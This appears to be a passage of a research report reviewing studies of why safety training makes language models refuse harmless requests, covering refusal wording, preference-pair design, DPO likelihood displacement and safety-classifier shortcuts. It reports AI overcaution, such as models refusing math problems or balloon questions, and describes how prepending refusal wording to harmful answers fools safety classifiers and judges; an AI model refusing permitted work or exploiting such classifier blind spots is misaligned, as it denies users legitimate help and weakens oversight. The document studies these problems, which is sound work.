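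The two sets of harmless examples differ in size and origin as well as in closeness to the harmful prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of closeness. In a smaller experiment that isolates it better, Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the level 2 and level 3 rewordings instead of the original triggers. Refusals of Koala prompts rose from 21.11% to 54.56% with level 2 and 60.34% with level 3, where the advantage over Alpaca disappeared. On Sorry-Bench, the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 7.95% to 3.46% and 4.23%, respectively. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that closeness itself matters. It is surprising that dropping a single element had such a large effect, and the result would be worth repeating on other models.

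Lu and colleagues changed the model's activations before training it on any refusals. They took 250 safe prompts that seem harmful from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and trained the model to produce different activations for the two groups at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. This contrastive refinement took less than a minute. They then ran the SFT described earlier, with the same data.

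The refinement substantially lowered $\mathcal{K}$ between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts, and over-refusal fell too. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the seemingly harmful prompts, up from 34% after SFT alone. Llama-3-8B went from 59% to 85% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 72% to 83%. The improvement from pushing the two groups apart suggests that similarity to harmful prompts contributes to over-refusal.

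The drawbacks were moderate. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 93% to 91% for Llama-3-8B, but rose from 72% to 81% for the smallest model. Llama-3-8B lost five points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and six on OpenBookQA, another question-answering test. A judge model chose the two larger models' answers over those of the same models after SFT alone only about 46% of the time.

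Some of the favorable results come from prompts the models had already trained on. All 250 seemingly harmful XSTest prompts were in the refinement data. Lu and colleagues used the same prompts to measure the drop in $\mathcal{K}$ and to track refusal probability afterwards, and the models answered 93% to 98% of them. Better evidence comes from OR-Bench and three other sets that were not used in training, where over-refusal also fell for every model. The improvement also appeared when GPT-5.1, rather than a search for refusal phrases, judged Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers. By that measure, the share of OR-Bench prompts the model answered rose from 65% to 80%.

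Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that separating the activations must reduce $\mathcal{K}$, but it has a gap. One step uses an inner product as an upper bound on the product of two norms, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the norms is at least as large as the inner product. The measured drop therefore supports the claim better than the proof does.

Their results also limit what we can conclude from Xue and colleagues' remedy. As a comparison, Lu and colleagues added the harmless XSTest prompts to the SFT data. This improved Qwen2.5-7B's result on OR-Bench from 34% to 53%, but made no difference to Llama-3-8B and slightly hurt the smallest model. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones are therefore not always enough. Xue and colleagues' examples closely matched the harmful training prompts and made up all of the harmless data, whereas Lu and colleagues added a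 small number to 20,000 ordinary instructions.

### The refusal of mathematics problems

Shared wording can hardly explain why the Llama-3 model refused 95.75% of the GSM8K problems after SFT with generic harmless data. A word problem about baseball cards has almost nothing in common with a request to commit burglary. The phrase search is unlikely to have inflated this figure, because it flagged none of the model's answers to these problems before training.

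The shared answer may be part of the reason. If every refusal example makes the same opening words more likely, even weak similarities between prompts could add up to a general tendency to refuse. But Alpaca should have counteracted this, since it trains the model to answer many kinds of ordinary requests.

The model may instead have learned whatever most easily distinguished the two training sets. Alpaca instructions differ from the harmful requests in subject and style as well as in harm, and a long word problem may not look enough like an Alpaca instruction for the model to answer it. The matched examples differ from the harmful requests mainly in harm, which would explain why they cut refusals of mathematics problems to 0.99% even though they are no more mathematical than Alpaca. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, training with generic harmless data can make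 a model refuse anything unfamiliar, which is a different problem from reacting to particular words.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the training method. With the same generic data, an uncensored version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.4% of the mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B showed almost no change on the hurricane question in Lu and colleagues' experiment, which had 20 Alpaca examples for every refusal.

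### What should carry over to preference pairs

These experiments mostly used SFT, but much the same reasoning applies to DPO. At the first token of the answer, the formula for a DPO update in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* simplifies to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \approx \eta \, \beta (1 - a) \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, (e^+ - e^-)$$

where $e^+$ marks the first token of the refusal, $e^-$ marks the first token of the complying answer, and $a$ is the probability that the DPO loss gives to the chosen answer winning. The similarity $\mathcal{K}(x', x)$ is the same as in SFT, so an update on the burglary request should still affect the harmless request about a filing cabinet.

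DPO also pushes down the probability of the complying answer, so if complying answers tend to begin with "Here are the steps", the model may become less likely to begin that way on harmless requests too. But the factor $1 - a$ limits how long each pair has an effect, because it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 when $a$ reaches 0.9.

There is also no good reason to expect preference training to resist misleading cues better than SFT does. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such cues in training data, for example by putting an irrelevant date in most of the correct answers. DPO was more robust than SFT on mathematics but less robust on questions about a document. But none of their tasks concerned safety, and most of the cues were in the answers, whereas refusal triggers are in the requests.

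Xue and colleagues also trained the uncensored Llama-3 model with reinforcement learning. A fixed rule rewarded or penalized the model's own answers, so the model had no refusals to copy. With generic harmless data, it refused none of the mathematics problems but 98.48% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which sound harmful. Refusing prompts that sound harmful is therefore not specific to SFT, although refusing mathematics problems may be. Matched harmless data again reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, to 57.09%, but the share of Sorry-Bench prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

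## What a standard refusal sentence teaches

Most answers in safety data open with nearly the same refusal sentence. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim kept the harmful requests fixed and changed only the answers. When they deleted the refusal statement and kept the rationale, models refused far fewer harmless requests and still refused nearly all the harmful ones.

### Splitting the refusal in two

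The safety examples came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write safe answers to 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot. Most of the answers were refusals. Adding a few hundred of these examples to ordinary training data made Llama models much safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues already suspected "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted to words that appear in both harmful and harmless requests.

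Kim and Kim used 256 of these examples and 1,024 ordinary ones from Alpaca. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rewrote each refusal as a refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then produced versions with only the statement or only the rationale. Two further versions changed how specific the rationale was. For a request about counterfeit money, the request-specific rationale is that counterfeiting money is illegal, and the generic one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

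They trained four base models on each version, using SFT with LoRA. The base models had no earlier chat or safety training. The table shows the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that each model answered after training.

| Safety answers in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
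| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Generic rationale | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Request-specific rationale | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Deleting the statement raised the share by 24 to 32 percentage points. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on full refusals apologized that it could not explain anything potentially harmful and advised caution when handling balloons. The model trained on rationales alone gave the steps, but when asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was highly illegal and dangerous.

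Naming the requested action in the rationale added 12 to 14 points over a generic rationale in every model. But putting a rationale after a refusal statement helped little, and three of the four models answered fewer harmless prompts with both than with the statement alone.

Length does not explain the difference. The rationales were about four times as long as the statements, so Kim and Kim also trained models on only the first sentence of each rationale, which is about as long as a statement. The Llama model then answered 74% of the harmless prompts, and the other three answered 69% or 70%. The effect holds for much larger models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 50% after training on full refusals and 75% after training on rationales. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 42% and 79%.

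Training on refusal statements did more damage as safety data increased, at least for Llama. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the model trained on statements alone went from answering 48% of the harmless prompts to 16%, while the model trained on rationales stayed at about 70%. The difference was smaller for the other models, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 points with either kind of answer.

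### The cost in safety, and a strict judge

Training on rationales alone raised the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, one of the two main safety tests, and left it at 2% on AdvBench, the other. The increase on MaliciousInstruct was larger in some other runs. With 512 safety examples, Mistral-7B complied with 12% of the prompts after training on rationales and 3% after training on full refusals. With 2,048 examples, the two kinds of training gave rates within a percentage point of each other on that test for all four models.

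Both tests consist of direct requests, which are fairly easy to refuse. Kim and Kim therefore added four harder sets, which include disguised harmful requests. On average across these sets, the Llama model complied with 20% of the prompts after training on rationales, 21% after full refusals and 25% after statements alone. In all four models, the average was one point lower with rationales than with full refusals. The refusal statement seems to add very little protection beyond what the rationale provides.

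The gain on harmless prompts is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as a refusal. The judge, again Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had instructions to count any apology, disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal, even if the model went on to help. For example, when asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model gave tips on shooting, but its answer counted as a refusal because it first apologized for having no physical abilities. A model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" probably produces more answers like this, so part of the gap may come from needless apologies in answers that still help.

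Kim and Kim checked the judge against human labels and found high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but they checked only answers from the Llama model trained on rationales, which we would expect to apologize least. A more lenient judge scored that model at 81% on the harmless prompts, up from 71%. There are no lenient scores for the models trained on statements, so we can't tell how much the gap would shrink. A second judge, GPT-5.1, gave nearly the same results, but it followed the same strict rules.

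These are also small training runs on base models. Meta's chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 85% of the harmless prompts under the same strict scoring and complied with 4% of MaliciousInstruct and 7% of AdvBench. A full training process can evidently do better on harmless prompts than any version in the table, but Meta has not published its safety data, so nobody outside the company can say what the refusals in it looked like.

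### Position, wording and keywords

Several further experiments tested which property of the refusal statement causes models to refuse harmless prompts. The next table again shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered. All the training answers contained a rationale.

| Addition to the rationale | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement at the start | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
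| Refusal statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Refusal statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| One of 15 refusal statements at the start | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| "Thank you for asking!" at the start | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| Nothing | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |

Moving the statement from the start to the end of the answer recovered about two thirds of the loss for Llama, although the words were almost the same. One likely reason is that a model writes from left to right, and each word affects what follows. "I'm sorry, but I cannot" can follow any request, and once the model has written it, a refusal is the natural way to continue. A rationale has to begin with a claim about the request, such as that counterfeiting is illegal, and few such claims fit a question about balloons. This agrees with other evidence, covered in a later section, that safety training mostly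 changes the first few tokens of an answer.

The most surprising result comes from the neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!" It has nothing to do with harm or refusal, yet adding it to the rationales lowered Llama's score by 27 points. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model thanked the user, warned that working with pipes could be dangerous and recommended a plumber. Without the opening, the model explained how to use epoxy putty. When safety answers start with a fixed phrase, a model can apparently learn to follow that phrase with a warning, whatever the phrase means. The drop was smaller for the other models, at 11 to 20 points, and Qwen2.5-7B lost only three points on OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts.

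Some developers vary the refusal sentence, which should help if the only problem is repetition. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws each refusal at random from 20 templates to avoid overfitting to a single pattern. Kim and Kim wrote 15 statements in different tones, from formal to empathetic. Compared with the original statements, these raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 14 to 16 percentage points for Llama and Mistral, but by only six for Qwen and not at all for Gemma. Mistral also became less safe, with compliance on AdvBench rising from 1% to 10%. Each of the 15 statements could still be a reply to any request, which may be why they didn't help more.

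In the last of these experiments, Kim and Kim tied the refusal statement to five keywords, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They made five training sets from the same 256 harmful requests, one for each keyword. In each set, the roughly 51 answers to requests containing that set's keyword had a refusal statement, and the rest had only a rationale. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword.

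| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts answered | "drug" | "kill" | "money" | "steal" | "shoot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statements | 80% | 82% | 60% | 64% | 88% |
| Statements for "drug" | 70% | 86% | 42% | 70% | 88% |
| Statements for "kill" | 80% | 76% | 42% | 64% | 88% |
| Statements for "money" | 86% | 80% | 36% | 64% | 88% |
| Statements for "steal" | 86% | 84% | 42% | 52% | 90% |
| Statements for "shoot" | 80% | 80% | 42% | 64% | 72% |

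For each keyword, the model answered the fewest prompts when the statements had been paired with that keyword. The individual differences are small, and the drop for "kill" is three prompts out of 50. The effect was also not always specific to the keyword. Compliance on "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the statements had been paired with "money", but it also fell in every other variant, reaching 42% with "drug" or "shoot", so only six points of the drop are specific to "money".

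Results from the other models strengthen this finding. In all 20 combinations of model and keyword, the matching training set gave the lowest compliance, and only two other sets tied with it. This pattern would be very unlikely by chance. About 50 refusal statements are therefore enough to make a model comply less often with requests containing a particular word, though the model may be responding to the kind of request rather than the word itself.

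In a final experiment, Kim and Kim did no training and instead put five example exchanges in a base model's prompt, three of them about harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the examples contained only rationales and 52% when they contained full refusals. The weights never changed, so the similarity between gradients described in the previous section can't have caused this difference. The base models had probably read many stock refusals already, and a few examples may be enough to make them imitate an overcautious assistant. Refusal statements in training may cause some of their damage the same way.

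### Inside the model's first word

To see how a refusal statement changes the start of an answer, Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. The entropy is zero if the model gives all the probability to one first token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, three equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.10.

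| Mean first-token entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Seemingly harmful prompts (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary prompts (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The low entropy for harmful prompts is expected because the model had learned to open every refusal in nearly the same way. For seemingly harmful prompts, entropy is closer to that of harmful prompts after training on full refusals, and closer to that of ordinary prompts after training on rationales. The other three models show the same pattern. But this may add little to what the refusal rates already show, because a model that wrongly refuses most of these prompts will also have low entropy for its first word on most of them.

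Kim and Kim also tested which words in the request the first token depends on. They replaced the internal representation of one request token at a time with that of a blank space and measured how much the entropy changed. They then sorted the results by hand according to whether the most influential words carried the meaning of the request, were risky words such as "kill", or were irrelevant.

Meaningful words dominated in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts for the Llama model trained on rationales, but in only seven for the model trained on full refusals. For the refusal-trained model, risky words dominated in 48 prompts and irrelevant words in 24. On 74 OKTest prompts, meaningful words dominated in 72 for the rationale-trained model and 10 for the refusal-trained model.

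This is the paper's most direct evidence that refusal statements make a model rely on surface cues, but it is less reliable than the refusal rates. The sorting took human judgment, and Kim and Kim don't say how they chose these prompts or whether the person sorting knew which model each result came from. If they chose prompts that one model refused and the other answered, the contrast would look larger than it is across the whole test.

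### The same shortcut in safety classifiers

Refusal wording can mislead safety classifiers as well as the chatbots that learn to write it. Companies use these classifiers to detect harmful answers and filter what chatbots produce. The classifiers learn from labelled answers rather than preference pairs.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels on answers to harmful prompts in two widely used classifier training sets.

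| Answer to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

None of the 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful, and only 0.6% of those in GR-Train are. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built GR-Train from four older datasets, and about two thirds of its examples come from WildGuardMix's training set, so the two counts are not independent.

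The pattern comes from how the data was made. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) labelled each answer separately for refusal and harm. They point out that an answer about killing a Python process is usually harmless whether it helps or refuses. To get a balanced set, they told various language models to refuse or comply with a prompt, and GPT-4 checked the results. A model that obeys an instruction to refuse will rarely add harmful help, so the two labels ended up almost inseparable on harmful prompts.

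The labels can all be correct, because a plain refusal is harmless. But the data lacks answers that combine a refusal with harmful help, so a classifier can label refusals correctly by recognizing their wording and ignoring the rest of the answer.

Feng and colleagues found that classifiers learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is harmless. When they added refusal wording to harmful answers without changing the harmful content, classifiers often relabeled the answers harmless. Classifiers trained on the two audited datasets were the most vulnerable overall, and neutral sentences affected them much less. Some classifiers with undisclosed training data had the same weakness, and smaller models were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

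Two classifiers trained on data from a third set, Aegis2, were barely more sensitive to refusal wording than to neutral sentences. This complicates the explanation, because refusals count as safe in Aegis2 too. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) set that rule in *AEGIS2.0*, but they also added 5,200 safe answers of different kinds, including some that explain the possible consequences, offer other help or steer toward a safer topic. This variety makes a stock phrase a less reliable sign of a safe answer, which may be why the classifiers depend on it less.

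That explanation is plausible but untested, since the classifiers differ in more than their data. A cleaner test would add the missing examples that combine refusal with harmful help to WildGuardMix and retrain the same classifier. Feng and colleagues instead switched off a small share of the internal components in seven trained classifiers. On one test set, this cut the failures at the start of an answer by 79% on average, while the classifiers recognized genuine refusals about as well as before. Treating refusal wording as proof of safety therefore seems partly separate from the ability to recognize a refusal.

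General-purpose models that act as safety judges often favor answers that begin with an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 such judges pairs of identical answers, with an apology added to the front of one. The right verdict is a tie, but nine judges favored the version with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One judge was almost unaffected, and one preferred the version without the apology. In a more realistic test, with answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by at most 15 points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

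A judge with this bias could pass it on to preference data, since many developers use a model to label which of two answers is better. Comparing the judge's labels with human ones may not reveal the problem, because if most of the safe answers in the comparison set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will match the human labels most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement were not necessarily harder to mislead.

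## How preference losses can be met without learning about harm

A preference loss falls whenever the model's probability of giving the chosen answer rises relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason. If the two answers in a pair differ in many ways besides harm, the model can learn to tell them apart by style. If they are nearly alike, training that lowers the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one, and a harmful answer can become more likely instead.

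### Pairs written by different models

Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of making safety pairs on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then with DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the share of 100 harmful AdvBench requests that led to an answer GPT-4o gave its worst harm rating.

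| Chosen answer, rejected answer | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer from the dataset, model's own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's, model's own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Larger model's, model's own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Best and worst from 6 small models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
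| Best and worst from 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Original human-labelled pair | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

The pairs in the top three rows, where the rejected answer is always the trained model's own, gave the worst results for every model. The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, gave the best results every time, but for three of the six models they beat the 11-model pool by only two or three requests. The table has no row for the models before DPO, so it can't show whether the worst methods made the models less safe or just failed to help.

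The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen responses, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the pairs came from the model's own ranked answers. Once a pair's loss reaches 0.01, it affects the model's updates only about a fiftieth as much as it did at the start, so the model learns little more from it.

Small changes in style are enough to produce a low preference loss. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used. A loss of 0.01 requires the two log ratios to differ by 46. The model can achieve this by making each token of GPT-4o's answer about 12% more probable and each token of its own answer about 11% less probable. A general drift toward GPT-4o's writing style could produce these shifts without changing which requests the model refuses.

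Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which scores a text by adding up weighted features, to measure how easily chosen answers can be distinguished from rejected ones. The scores of the two groups hardly overlapped for the GPT-4o pairs but overlapped a good deal for the model's own answers. Across all models and datasets, the safest models were trained on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Models were less safe when separation was nearly perfect, and also when it was poor, perhaps because the two answers then hardly differed in safety.

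This is a correlation across a few kinds of dataset, which differ in more than separability. The best method also used a reward model to check which answer was safer, while the worst ones had no check. Comparing the table's first row with its human-labelled row is more informative, because both use the same chosen answers and differ only in the source of the rejected answer. Using the model's own answer as the rejected one raised the share of harmful answers by 27 to 37 percentage points in all six models.

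The model's own answer may sometimes have been safer than the chosen one, which would also explain this comparison. Kumar and colleagues' audit supports this possibility, since GPT-4o-mini rated most chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. Pairs with a less safe chosen answer would teach the model to comply without any shortcut. This explanation is weaker for the GPT-4o pairs, because GPT-4o probably refused most of these requests.

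Wang and colleagues also tried to find the cue, starting from a model with a 51% rate. The rate was 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. So the cue, if there is one, is not length, formatting or relevance alone.

Other work makes it plausible that a model could meet the loss by learning a style cue. *Style over Substance*, a 2026 audit of preference data for descriptions of emotions, found that a classifier based on word frequencies could identify with 99.5% accuracy which of seven systems had written a text. When the human label disagreed with the usual ranking of the systems, trained judges followed the ranking in 63% to 80% of pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that answers from a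 fixed pair of generator models can be trivially easy to tell apart by style. It argues for drawing both answers from a pool of models and letting a safety judge assign the labels, so that no one model always writes the preferred answer. A cue can remain even then, for example if the safer models in the pool also tend to write longer answers.

Some developers already work this way. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia generated safe and unsafe answers with five open models and picked one of each at random for every harmful prompt. However, some of the unsafe answers came from jailbreak templates, which may have given those answers a distinctive style.

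Pairs whose chosen and rejected answers come from different writers can still teach a model to resist kinds of harmful requests that were left out of training. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used DPO with LoRA to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to resist requests for hate speech. The chosen answers were refusals from Google's Gemini, and the rejected ones were the Llama model's own harmful outputs. The researchers left out every prompt about Native Americans, yet the share of those prompts that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. In a second run they left out one type of attack, which presents hate speech as an exercise in logic, and resistance to it rose from 6% to 39%.

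The rejected answer was always harmful in Brito and colleagues' pairs, unlike in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs, and this may be why the training worked. But Brito and colleagues tested no harmless prompts, so a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling these attacks would have done just as well.

### What the DPO loss leaves out

DPO can also fail when the model ranks every pair correctly for a good reason. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the model's current probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the reference model's. The DPO loss then simplifies to

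$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \rho^{-\beta}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{p^+/p^-}{q^+/q^-}$$

The number $\rho$ is the factor by which the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one have grown. Halving both $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves $\rho$ unchanged, and the formula does not include the probability of any other answer.

Imagine a model that can give only three answers to a harmful request: refusal A, refusal B or compliance. The training pair prefers A to B. Here are two possible outcomes:

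| Answer | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Compliance | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.608 |

In outcome 1, A's probability has fallen to two thirds of its old value and B's to one ninth, so $\rho$ is 6. The loss is $\log(1 + 6^{-0.1})$, or about 0.608. The loss has fallen, but the model now complies 65% of the time, up from 10%. Outcome 2 has almost the same loss, although the model still refuses 90% of the time.

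Lowering the rejected answer's probability is often the easier way to reduce the loss. Refusal A starts at 0.45, so its probability can at most slightly more than double, while B's can fall tenfold again and again. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, explaining that the rejected answer can come to dominate training because the loss uses logarithms. When both answers lose probability, that probability tends to concentrate on outputs the model was already likely to produce, according to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026). The effect is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 earlier works for it.

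The loss also ignores how unlikely a refusal was to begin with. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tried to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful prompts by using DPO on pairs the model had generated itself. After training, it ranked nearly every training pair correctly. From their figures, the chosen refusals became about 5,000 times more probable on average, and the rejected answers fell to about a sixth of their former probability. Yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.

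An extremely improbable answer can become 5,000 times more likely and still almost never appear. The gain may also have come mostly from later tokens, which matter only if the model starts to refuse. The test used only sixteen prompts, but it shows that using a model's own answers is not enough to make DPO work. SFT on refusals mixed with helpful answers worked much better on the second generation of the model, which refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts.

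### When similar answers displace refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that outcome 1 can happen to real models. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability during successful preference training. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

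The simplest experiments in "Unintentional Unalignment" used a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. With a setup this simple, noisy data or long answers can't be the only cause of the drop.

A language model scores each possible next word by comparing the word's vector with the model's internal state. As a toy example, suppose each vector had a single entry: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. (Training also changes the word vectors, which this example ignores.) Each word's score changes in proportion to its entry, so "Never" loses 2, "No" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1. The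 score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. What "No" and "Never" have in common cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction can favor an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the same kind of analysis, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

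Here $H^+$ is the sum of the model's final-layer internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term estimates how strongly pushing the rejected answer down also pushes the chosen one down. The second estimates how much pushing the chosen answer up raises its probability. Two identical answers score 0, and less similar ones usually score below that. On general preference data, ranking sets of pairs from lowest to highest score also ranked them from smallest to largest loss of probability for the chosen answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these losses.

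The safety experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every training prompt from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. Although the training was meant only to increase refusals, DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

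For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. This report doesn't count these as refusal preference pairs, because the rejected answer doesn't comply. A developer gets them by sampling from a model that already refuses and keeping every pair. The Apertus developers got no pair from most harmful prompts because their model never complied, and they may have been better off without pairs of two refusals.

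Pairs with one refusal and one complying answer tended to have lower length-adjusted CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training only on pairs of two complying answers lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

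Filtering on this scale throws away most of the data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that similar pairs still contain useful information and propose a way to use them without a margin loss. Their method makes small random changes to the weights, checks whether each one raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and combines the results into an update. This would rule out outcome 1 in principle, because A must rise. But the reported gains are mainly in judged answer quality, so it is unclear whether the method protects refusals.

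### Training the refusal and the harmful answer separately

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, reply to both problems by giving up the difference. They note that DPO soon stops raising the refusal's probability once the margin has grown. Their loss, called DOOR, has a separate term for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

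The first term is SFT on the refusal, preceded by the opening tokens of the harmful answer, $y^-_{<k}$, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The second term pushes the harmful answer below its original probability. In the invented example, with no harmful opening, the first term would rise from 0.80 to 1.20 as A fell from 0.45 to 0.30, so this loss would reflect the damage that DPO's loss does not. A variant, W-DOOR, puts more weight on tokens such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal.

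The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. All four methods trained the model on refusals that followed harmful openings.

| Training | Attacker writes the start of the answer | Attacker adds an optimized string to the prompt | Attack over several turns | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
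| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

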